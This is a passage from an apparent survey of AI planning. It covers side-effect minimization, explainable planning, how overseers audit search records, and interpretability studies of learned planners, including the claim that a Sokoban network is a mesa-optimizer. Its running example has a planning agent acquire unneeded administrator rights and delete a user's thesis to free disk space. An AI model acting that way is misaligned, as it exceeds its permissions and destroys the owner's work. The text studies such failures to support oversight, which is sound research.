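The eager translation therefore penalizes each action for every fact it adds that wasn't true at the start and every fact it deletes that was. This can overcount, because the penalty remains even if a later action reverses the change. Suppose the agent gets administrator rights, purges the cache and then uses drop-admin. The plan's true disruption is 2, for the lost cache and the free space, but the eager translation counts 3 because it includes the temporary administrator rights. This is an error in measuring disruption, but a safety engineer might prefer it, because the agent could have misused those rights while it held them.

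No value of ω protects the thesis under either translation. The planner minimizes a total that is 1 + 2ω for deleting the thesis and 2 + 3ω for purging the cache. Deletion has the lowest total and is also the least disruptive plan, so there is no trade-off for ω to adjust.

The experiments ran one optimal planner, A\* with the LM-Cut heuristic, on 1,847 benchmark tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The planner solved 948 of the original tasks. It solved between 863 and 893 with the eager translation, depending on ω, but at most 138 with the lazy one. On tasks the planner could solve in every version, the lazy translation could take ten to 100,000 times as long to solve as the original.

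| Translation | Weight ω | Less disruptive than the original plan | More disruptive than the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.001 | 109 of 869 | 7 |
| Eager | 1 | 120 of 867 | 11 |
| Eager | 1,000 | 154 of 828 | 11 |
| Lazy | 0.001 | 14 of 138 | 0 |
| Lazy | 1 | 43 of 123 | 0 |
| Lazy | 1,000 | 46 of 123 | 0 |

The new plan was usually no better than the original. The highest share of improved plans was 37 percent, from the lazy translation with the highest weight, but that figure covers only the 123 tasks that were easy enough to solve this way. When there was a trade-off, it could be large. In one satellite-scheduling task, the original plan cost 9 and changed eight facts, while a plan that cost 12 changed only three. Some plans for that task changed fewer facts than the original without costing more than 9.

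The results for ω = 0.001 are the most relevant to the choice of planner. With such a small weight, disruption should do little more than break ties between otherwise equally good plans, yet the eager translation improved about one plan in eight. In those tasks, an optimal planner had apparently made unnecessary changes only because the task didn't penalize disruption. Another optimal planner might have chosen a more or less disruptive plan.

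### Harms that the model leaves out

All of these methods count changes in the planner's model. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as a change in the real world, which an inaccurate model may fail to predict. They expect incomplete goals to become more common as programs learn planning models from data. When an expert writes a model and a goal together, the model usually contains little beyond what the goal is about, but someone who uses a learned model may not know what is in it.

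They describe six ways a person can end up giving a planner an incomplete goal. The right-hand column below shows whether minimising side effects in the model would help, which is an inference from how the methods work.

| Reason the goal is incomplete | Would minimising side effects help? |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't think of the side effect, though the model includes it | Yes |
| The person misunderstands what a fact in the model refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small" | Sometimes |
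| The person doesn't know that the model has a fact for it | Yes |
| The model has no fact for it | No |
| The model wrongly treats it as impossible | No |
| The person expects the planner to use common sense | Only if the model includes the effect |

A learned model could therefore make planning safer as well as riskier. If the model records whether a vase is broken, a planner can avoid breaking it even if nobody mentions the vase. Klassen and colleagues recommend that learning programs record more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires. But a more detailed model gives a planner more trivial changes to count. If the disk-space model recorded every temporary file in the cache as a separate fact, purging the cache could count as thousands of side effects and deleting the thesis as one.

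Asking people can help a planner avoid side effects that its model doesn't include. Klassen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a planner offers the user several different plans. A user who knows that one plan would destroy something can choose another. This takes time, and the user has to notice the problem.

### Other people in the same environment

Klassen and colleagues' definitions of goal and policy side effects assume that the first agent finishes its plan before anyone else acts, so they don't cover people who act at the same time as the agent.

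The score also covers only the next goal. Each attempt starts again from the saved state, so a plan can score 0 even if the other agents can't all succeed. Suppose the agent leaves enough disk space for the author to save a new draft or for the auditor to archive the log, but not both. The score doesn't reflect this conflict because each goal is reachable on its own.

Minimising changes is riskier when other people are also making changes. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 (quoted by Klassen and colleagues) that an agent penalised for any difference from the initial state would also resist changes caused by nature or other agents. Classical planning models contain no other actors, so they don't reveal this problem. On a real computer, an agent that tried to keep the disk in its original state might restart a log that the auditor had stopped on purpose.

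Weld and Etzioni found a similar problem when they considered extending their constraints to other people's actions. An agent that enforced restore constraints on everyone could tidy up while a person was still working, because it wouldn't know what the person was trying to do or when they had finished. They also guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

Preserving other people's options avoids some of this, because it doesn't require the world to stay the same. Several earlier reinforcement learning methods preserve only the agent's own options. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) applies the same concern to reinforcement learning by adding other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's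 own reward. In small grid worlds, the resulting behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless, depending on how much weight the other agents received.

The method can also be used against people. Klassen and colleagues note that a planner that can calculate which goals a plan would block can just as well search for one that blocks as many as possible.

### Changes in what people know

An agent can cause trouble without damaging any objects by changing what people know. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, broaden the study of side effects to include unintended changes in knowledge or belief. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards can leave people unable to find things. They extended an existing reinforcement-learning method to avoid some of these effects, but only in certain cases.

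In the disk-space task, the plan that stops the log has this kind of effect, because the auditor loses both a record and the means of finding out what happens next. Even the cache plan can leave people falsely believing that the agent has no administrator rights.

In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023) show how a classical planner can take beliefs into account. They represent statements such as "Alice believes that the object is in the kitchen" as facts, and reward plans for satisfying preferences about them. A preference can be for other agents to have true beliefs, to have false beliefs, to not rule something out, or to believe a particular statement whether or not it is true.

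In one test, eight agents each had a secret and could move around and make announcements, true or false. Without preferences, the planner LAMA found a plan with 4 actions. With preferences for spreading true beliefs, it found one with 19 actions that satisfied 63 of the 64 preferences. Keeping people informed can therefore make a plan much longer. It also isn't always desirable, since someone who changes a bank password usually doesn't want others to learn the new one. The same method can also reward false beliefs, so the safety of the plan depends on which preferences the engineer chooses.

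### Comparing planners on the same task

No published experiment seems to have run different kinds of planner on the same tasks and counted their plans' side effects. Klassen and colleagues changed the task, and Pozanco and colleagues used one search method throughout. Comparing how much disruption the plans cause would be simple, because it requires only the initial and final states. But the results might not reveal much about harm. Standard benchmarks are built as if the goal covered everything people want, as Klassen and colleagues point out, and the facts they include are mostly things like the location of a truck.

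*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) comes fairly close to such an experiment. It kept the problems fixed and varied how much of the uncertainty the planner's model included. To save time, a planner can ignore some possible outcomes of each action and replan if one of them occurs. But stopping to replan can be unsafe in some situations. For example, a robot that ignores the chance of slipping off the pavement may have to replan in the middle of the street.

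Saisubramanian and Zilberstein count a negative side effect each time the agent enters a risky state for which it has no planned action, rather than counting changed facts or blocked goals. They compared three models: one with only the most likely outcome of each action, one with two outcomes, and a mixed one. The mixed model includes every outcome in states with an estimated chance of at least 25 percent of leading to a risky state, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. The table gives average counts over 100 trials for four of the sixteen problem settings.

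| Problem | One outcome | Two outcomes | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging an electric car (EV-RF-1) | 12.91 | 7.16 | 0 |
| Racetrack (Ring-5) | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 |
| Sailing (80, middle) | 52.9 | 11.61 | 0 |
| Sailing (40, middle) | 9.59 | 33.15 | 1.11 |

The mixed model had or tied for the lowest count in fourteen of the sixteen settings. Its plans cost at most about 17 percent more than the optimum, and it was faster than planning with every outcome. In two of the sailing problems, the model with two outcomes did worse than the model with one, so adding detail doesn't help if it is the wrong detail. The experiment shows that a planner's simplifications can create risks on a fixed problem. It doesn't show whether one search method is safer than another, because the differences come mainly from the model.

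Planners that stop at an adequate plan often include unnecessary actions. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) reports that 50 percent of the actions in Freelunch Madagascar's plans were redundant in a domain about data networks, and 55 percent of those in YAHSP3's plans were redundant in a domain about hiking. These are extreme cases from different domains, so they don't show which planner is worse.

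Redundant actions differ from side effects, though some cause them. Driving a truck away and back wastes two actions but leaves the truck where it started. In an example from Salerno and colleagues, the goal is to put block B on block A, but the plan begins by picking up block C and stacking it on block D. Those two actions aren't needed for the goal, and they leave C in a new place. Removing only one of them makes the plan invalid, because the robot arm would either still be holding C or have nothing to stack. A program therefore has to look for groups of actions to remove, and finding the remaining plan with the lowest total action cost is NP-complete.

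Removing redundant actions can also discard the harmless part of a plan. Suppose a planner returns get-admin, purge-cache, delete-thesis, which frees space twice. Either the first two actions or the last one can be removed. *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans* (Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani, 2014) describes an algorithm that first removes the redundant group with the highest total cost. If get-admin and purge-cache together cost more than delete-thesis, the algorithm would remove them and keep delete-thesis.

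## What can be read from a plan and from the search behind it

Redundant actions also make a plan harder to understand. Someone who reads the plan get-admin, purge-cache, delete-thesis can see what the agent will do, but not why it frees space twice. A person overseeing a planner may want to know what it will do, why it takes a particular step, why it didn't choose another plan, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. The table shows how much of this someone can learn from each planner's record, based on how the algorithms work.

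| Planner | What will it do? | Why this step? | Why not another plan? | Would it have done something worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward search | The state after every step | Nothing directly, but a reader can work it out from the plan | The cost of the alternatives it generated | Only the harmful plans it happened to generate |
| Backward chaining | The steps, but not what they destroy | The path to the goal, or the causal links | The subgoals it abandoned and the threats it couldn't remove | Only the harmful plans it happened to generate |
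| HTN | The state after every step | The task that the step belongs to | The other methods it tried | Every action the library can reach, from any initial state |
| MCTS | The next action, and samples of what may follow | An average score and a number of samples | The same two numbers for each alternative | Very little |

An HTN planner's explanations use the names its author chose for tasks and methods. The agent runs get-admin because that is part of free-space, and the author would probably explain it the same way. But the planner doesn't check whether a method's name matches what the method does, so a method called clear-temporary-files could contain delete-thesis.

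### Recovering the purpose of a step

A reader can work out what the steps are for in a plan found by forward search by tracing each precondition and each goal fact back to the most recent earlier step that adds it, or to the initial state if no step does. Each match is a causal link, like those a partial-order planner records. No step in between can have deleted the fact, because then the plan wouldn't work.

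For the plan get-admin, purge-cache, this produces three links: the initial state supplies the cache, get-admin supplies the rights to purge it, and purge-cache supplies the free space. For the plan get-admin, delete-thesis, no link starts at get-admin, so the agent acquired rights it never used.

Much of backward chaining's advantage in readability therefore comes from bookkeeping. The reconstructed links can still differ from the ones the planner used in its search. In the plan get-admin, purge-cache, delete-thesis, the last two steps both free space. The rule above credits delete-thesis with freeing the space, which makes the first two steps look pointless. Crediting purge-cache is just as consistent with the plan, but makes the deletion look pointless. Only links recorded during the search show which step the planner was using to free the space.

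Links are most useful in long plans, where a step and its purpose can be far apart. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives an example from an electricity network. The planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network could meet peak demand in the evening. By evening, the load would have been too high to make the change.

### Contrastive questions

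Causal links show what a step is for, but not why the planner chose it over the alternatives. Fox and colleagues point out that someone who asks "why did you do that?" often means "why didn't you do what I would have done?" Questions that compare a choice with an alternative in this way are called contrastive. It is obvious that the action brought the agent closer to the goal, so that reply doesn't help, and the heuristic values that guided the search mean little to most users.

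Fox and colleagues propose testing the action a user would have chosen in place of the planner's. A program follows the plan up to the disputed step, inserts the user's action, and plans again from there. The user can then compare the two plans by cost or by another measure, such as safety. However, the planner may undo the user's action and return to its original plan, in which case the comparison shows only the effect of the detour.

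Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, began by studying what people ask about plans. They showed 15 participants plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. In about 90 percent of all the questions, participants contrasted a choice in the plan with an alternative. The most common type of question, with 75 instances, was why the plan included a particular action.

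Their method turns each question into a constraint, such as "don't use this action", and adds it to the task. The same planner then solves the new task, and the user sees both plans. In a test with randomly generated questions, the median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem, though the planner failed to solve 86 of 840 constrained tasks in the time allowed. On harder problems, the constraint often led to a better plan than the original. A planner that doesn't guarantee optimal plans may not have chosen the alternative because it didn't find it.

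On the disk-space task with the goal {space}, a user might ask why the agent deletes the thesis. If delete-thesis is forbidden, the plan takes two steps instead of one, so the explanation is that deleting the thesis saves a step. This is accurate and shows that the planner gives no weight to the thesis. But the user has to ask about the right action, which is harder in a plan with hundreds of steps.

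In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand a warehouse plan. Half saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them side by side without highlighting. The first group's median response to statements that the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree", while the second group's was "neutral". Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind each decision. The method can't explain that logic, because it works with any planner and so doesn't show how a particular one searches.

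Users may also ask why they can't have everything they want. One way to answer is to find a minimal conflict, a set of goals that can't all be achieved together even though any smaller subset can. In the disk-space task, the agent can achieve any two of freeing space, keeping the thesis and not acquiring administrator rights, but not all three. The user can then see exactly which choice they face, and the explanation doesn't depend on the planner.

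*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model makes such explanations more useful. The study's 131 participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 minimal conflicts. One group chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. The other could ask questions in its own words, and language models translated between the user and the program that computed the conflicts.

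The language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but its plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 compared with 20.5 for the template group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Users in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the system suggested some, and these made up 62 percent of the questions the language-model group asked. If overseers rely on suggestions as heavily, the program that writes the suggestions largely determines which problems overseers notice.

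### Model reconciliation

A plan can also seem strange because the user has a different picture of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model. If π is the planner's optimal plan and M is the user's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

C(π, M) = C\*(M),

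where C(π, M) is the plan's cost in that model and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. In other words, the user can now see that no cheaper plan exists. A search through possible corrections finds the smallest set that achieves this.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan for carrying a block is to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. A user who doesn't know about the tucking expects three steps instead of four. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan.

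The smallest explanation can stop working when the user learns more. In the example, the user also doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers it. If they later learn only the first fact, the robot's plan will seem impossible. To prevent this, the robot could also explain at the start that tucking lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call explanations that remain valid after any further corrections monotonic.

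These corrections move the user's model toward the planner's, which is a problem when the planner's model is the one that needs fixing. Suppose the agent plans to delete the thesis for the goal {space}, while its owner assumes that the goal is {space, thesis}. The smallest complete explanation is that keeping the thesis isn't part of the goal. The owner now understands the plan, but should change the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this, noting that the user may respond by negotiating changes to the robot's model.

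A minimal explanation can also leave out the fact that matters most. Suppose the owner did type the goal {space}, but wrongly believes that delete-thesis keeps a backup. The plan already looks optimal to them, so the explanation is empty. For oversight, it would be better to explain every difference between the owner's beliefs and the planner's model that affects what the plan destroys, whether or not the plan looks optimal.

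A follow-up with the same main title, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), tested the approach in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. In one experiment, 22 participants explained a robot's route to a teammate who had an outdated map. With no limit on how much information to give, most marked every difference between the maps, but when the instructions asked for as little information as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation.

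In the other experiment, 27 participants had the outdated map and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But every route was workable, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations also make people trust a robot that deserves less trust.

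The same experiment included "explicable" plans, which avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects. Their average cost was 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's optimal plans. Explanations of the optimal plans contained 2.5 corrections on average. Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan matched their map, but still asked about a third of the time.

All of this requires knowing what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumes the planner has the user's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) covers methods for cases where the planner has only part of that model, or must learn from users' feedback which steps need explaining.

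### Reading a search tree

Fox and colleagues call most planners transparent, at least to their programmers, because every choice follows a known rule. The record of a search does contain the calculations that produced the decision, whereas an explanation written afterwards may omit them or get them wrong. But a person may not be able to use the record, even if it is faithful.

The most obvious obstacle to reading a search is its size. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) argues that a person can easily spot a problem in a short plan, but larger searches can overwhelm them. A full trace is too complex to understand, while any simplification loses some accuracy. It is also unclear how to summarise a whole branch of a search tree in a few words, since the details that matter depend on which alternative the user has in mind. Weld and Bansal propose letting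 users ask for more detail until they are satisfied.

A further problem with MCTS is that it samples unpromising actions only a few times. In the earlier example with ten samples, a reader can see from the average scores why the search favours delete-thesis, but the scores contain no information about the thesis itself. Four samples of get-admin are also too few to learn much about what the agent could have done with administrator rights.

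*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer questions about a saved search tree. Earlier systems relied on logic templates that experts had to rewrite when the task changed. In the new system, the language model identifies the state and action a question concerns. If the tree has too few samples there, the planner runs more simulations from that point. The language model then writes an answer.

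The extra simulations help show what would have happened, but they weren't part of the original decision. If they show that a rejected action was better, the reason it was rejected is that the search hadn't explored it enough.

Lu and colleagues tested the system with 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in the ice. It correctly identified the action in question 15 times. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check for whether they mentioned the key evidence, but an answer can mention evidence and still report it incorrectly. One sample answer puts the risk of moving down at 34.1 percent in one paragraph and 78.4 percent in the next. Lu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and have not yet run a user study.

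In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), Lam, Lin and colleagues had people inspect the tree directly. Their agent played a strategy game in which two players send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. It used a fixed-depth search rather than MCTS, but like AlphaZero it used neural networks to choose which actions to consider and to score the final states. Another network predicted the result of each action.

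The search looked only two decisions ahead, but a single decision could still involve 3,000 final states, because the search considered 20 of the agent's actions and 10 of its opponent's at the first step, then 5 and 3 at the second. Lam and colleagues call such a search tree a sound certificate of the decision, but say that a person may find it impossible to understand in full.

Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games the agent had lost. They focused on moments just before the agent's estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. In one predicted future, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the opponent had troops that none of its buildings could produce. The explicit tree therefore let them find serious errors without understanding the whole search.

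These people had built the agent, knew which games had gone wrong, and could compare its predictions with known rules. The tree also described each state in terms they understood, such as troops and base health. They would understand much less of a tree from a simulator that represents a computer as a block of memory.

The scores are harder to check than the predictions. If the value network gives a state an 88.8 percent chance of winning, the rules of the game don't show whether that is right. KataGo's search record would have shown an almost certain win shortly before it lost its ring of stones. The tree also doesn't contain the network's reasons, so a reader may be able to see every step but not why the network gave the scores that decide the search's outcome.

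### Clear plans with bad aims

Delete-thesis is the easiest plan in the disk-space task to understand because it has one step with an obvious purpose. The goal {space} is enough to justify it, whichever planner is used. Weld and Bansal warn that a formally correct plan may still be disastrous, because the planner's model rests on assumptions and goals are usually incomplete. A readable plan helps only if someone reads it and notices what the goal leaves out.

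A good explanation could even make people less likely to notice a harmful plan. Weld and Bansal cite a 1991 research review in which the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that simply presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think it more likely to be true. None of the user studies described here tested whether explanations help people notice harmful plans.

A harmless plan can also come from a planner whose goal does not rule out harm. Suppose an engineer raises the cost of delete-thesis to 3 and leaves the goal as {space}. An optimal planner now gets administrator rights and then either purges the cache or stops the log, for a total cost of 2. If the cache is already empty and the log has already stopped, the same planner deletes the thesis. With the goal {space, thesis}, it would instead report that no plan exists. When there is a cache to purge, the planner may return the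 same plan, with the same causal links, for either goal.

The search record can reveal the difference. In both cases, A\* generates the state that follows delete-thesis. That state is a dead end when the goal is {space, thesis}, but when the goal is {space}, it satisfies the goal and remains on the frontier at a cost of 3, one more than the chosen plan. An auditor should therefore check the record for harmful states and also for harmful plans that the planner rejected only because they had a higher cost.

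But a search that stops at its first solution may never generate such a plan, so an auditor also needs to run the planner in other situations. Weld and Bansal similarly suggest judging a system's intelligibility by how well a person can predict how changing its input would change its output. For a planner, this means changing the initial state, the costs or the available actions and checking what it does.

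The number of cases grows quickly, since 20 facts that can each be true or false give more than a million initial states. In an HTN planner, listing every action the library can reach covers all these cases at once, though it may raise false alarms. MCTS must be run several times on each case, because its random sampling can lead to a different choice each time.

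## Planning that neural networks learn by themselves

Apart from running test cases, most ways to check a planner depend on parts that somebody wrote, such as an action list, a method library or a search record. A neural network that has learned to plan from rewards or examples has none of these. Its designers chose its architecture, but training determined how it finds a plan. Researchers have to examine its internal computations to learn whether it searches forward, chains backward or does something else.

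### Probes and interventions

A network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a concept from these activations. If a probe can predict from the activations which way the network will move ten steps later, the activations contain information about that move.

However, the network may not use this information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's later outputs, though the task requires no planning. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), push it in a chosen direction (steering), or replace it with its value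 from a run on a different input (patching).

A network can also use a plan without having searched for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. It defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

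### A network that plays Sokoban

The learned planner that researchers understand best plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, DRC(3,3), uses a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It has only 1.29 million parameters, and its three layers run three times before each move. Training rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and finishing a level, and subtracted 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave it a search algorithm or a model of the game's rules.

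The network's behaviour already suggested planning, because it solves more levels when it has time to think. Giving it six "thinking steps" before the first move, during which it sees the same picture and its actions have no effect, raised its success rate by 4.7 percent.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for the plan itself. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both were much more accurate than probes given only the picture of the board. When drawn as arrows, the two probes' predictions formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets.

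They then tried to make the network carry out a worse plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box, and tested 200 versions of each kind. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route. They also added the probe's direction for moving into the long route at the start of that route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

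| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

These levels were handcrafted and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Interventions with this probe produced the intended push in 49 percent of cases, or 82.5 percent if success in any of the three alternative directions counted. The failed pushes seem to have been mainly ones that would have trapped the box. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed and followed a better plan.

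In the same study, the player sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these cycles and argue that most of them give the network time to compute. Most cycles begin in the first five steps, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during a cycle than at other times. Giving the network six thinking steps before its first move eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles. The researchers also trained versions that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These versions stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent walking in cycles or standing still stayed about the same.

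A program that strips redundant actions from plans would delete these circles, because the remaining moves still solve the level. But the network might not have found those moves without the circles. An action can help a learned planner work out its plan even if the plan doesn't need that action, and no causal link would show that purpose.

### Forward from the boxes, backward from the targets

Bush and colleagues judged from examples of plans forming that the process looked like bidirectional search, with routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by their definition of search. They could not find a value for each candidate plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of nodes A\* expanded on it.

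In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out the same network's algorithm from its weights. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 channels store the plan, mostly as separate channels for each direction of movement. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 random plan channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

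The weights build a plan through five processes:

1. Starting: the network activates a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target.
2. Extending: on each pass, the weights extend these segments, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Stopping: walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which keep a path from running through them.
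4. Pruning: the weights that extend a path also carry negative values back along it. This erases a path that leads nowhere and lets another take its place, a form of backtracking.
5. Choosing: where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Experiments supported this account. On a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

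So the network combines forward search with backward chaining, but it records only directions attached to squares, not the complete states used in forward search or the lists of facts still needed used in backward chaining. The fifth process also resolves part of the doubt from 2024, since rival plans exist side by side and compete. But they compete square by square, and the network doesn't seem to compute a separate score for each whole plan.

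Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as proof that agentic "mesa-optimizers" exist. A mesa-optimizer is a system that has learned, through training, to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. AI safety researchers worry that the learned goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. In this network the difference is harmless. The reward penalises every step, but the plan channels don't record path length. The network still usually chooses shorter paths, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

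The claim seems fair under that broad definition, but this network is very well suited to study. It is tiny and plays one game. Each square of the board has its own place in the activations, which makes a plan much easier to find than in a language model. Even so, the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They analysed one trained network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

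### Trees, graphs and chess

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have also learned recognisable planning algorithms on small tasks. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a goal node. The input listed the tree's connections in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The network solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

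This network chains backward. Suppose the tree has the connections 1→2, 1→3, 3→5 and 3→6, and the goal is 6. The first layer stores each connection's starting node alongside its end node and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. The next layer looks up the connection that ends in 6 and copies its starting node, 3. This lookup is the simplest form of regression. The layer after that repeats it for 3 and finds 1. Since 1 is the root, the first step must be to 3.

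To test this explanation, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the layer passes on only that node, the swap should make no difference. The network kept close to 100 percent of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

Backward chaining suits trees because each node has only one parent, whereas forward search would have to choose between branches. The network uses one layer for each step, so it runs out of layers after five steps. On longer paths, it also works backward from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them where they overlap. If that isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb and prefers child nodes that aren't dead ends. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the connections from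 the leaves up.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studied general graphs, where a node can have several parents. Its six-layer network also received a start and a goal, but learned to merge paths across the whole graph in parallel. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If the set for node 1 includes 3, and the set for 3 includes 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so the number of nodes the network can search grows exponentially with its depth. The sets could equally contain nodes that lead to each node, and the analysis does not determine which direction the network uses.

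The two algorithms overlap, since Brinkmann and colleagues' network also merges paths when the goal is far away. Path merging doesn't fit any of the classical categories well, because it has no frontier or current node and does the same work for nodes unrelated to the goal.

What a network learned also depended heavily on its training examples. When Saparov and colleagues generated graphs without special care, most goals were only a step or two away, and a network trained on them did badly on longer searches. Training on graphs designed to defeat shortcuts produced nearly perfect results. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14, but no more. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the network larger didn't help. Letting networks write out the search step by step made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on large graphs. These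 models were very small, and Saparov and colleagues say that much larger ones might learn to search.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without its tree search. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Changing the network's activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on its choice of the current move. An MCTS planner that uses such a network as its evaluator may therefore look ahead partly inside the network, where the search tree doesn't record it. The study doesn't show how the network finds these moves or whether it compares alternatives.

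### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it may prepare for a later word before writing it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by Lindsey and colleagues of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activations representing "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

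*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that the method takes a lot of resources to reproduce. Several studies have since looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download.

In this research, "forward planning" means that a model represents a later word in advance and that this representation helps produce the word. "Backward planning" means that the model chooses earlier words to fit the planned one, as when it writes "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit". Backward planning in this sense is largely unrelated to backward chaining, because its definition doesn't require the model to work out preconditions step by step.

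Hanna and Ameisen first tested how five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, choose between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it will write "accountant" next. Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". They then broke the models' activations down into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. This worked even in some of the smaller models, so those models had the beginnings of the planning mechanism.

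This is planning over a distance of one word. Rhyming couplets need more, and there the results seem to conflict.

### An apparent conflict over rhymes

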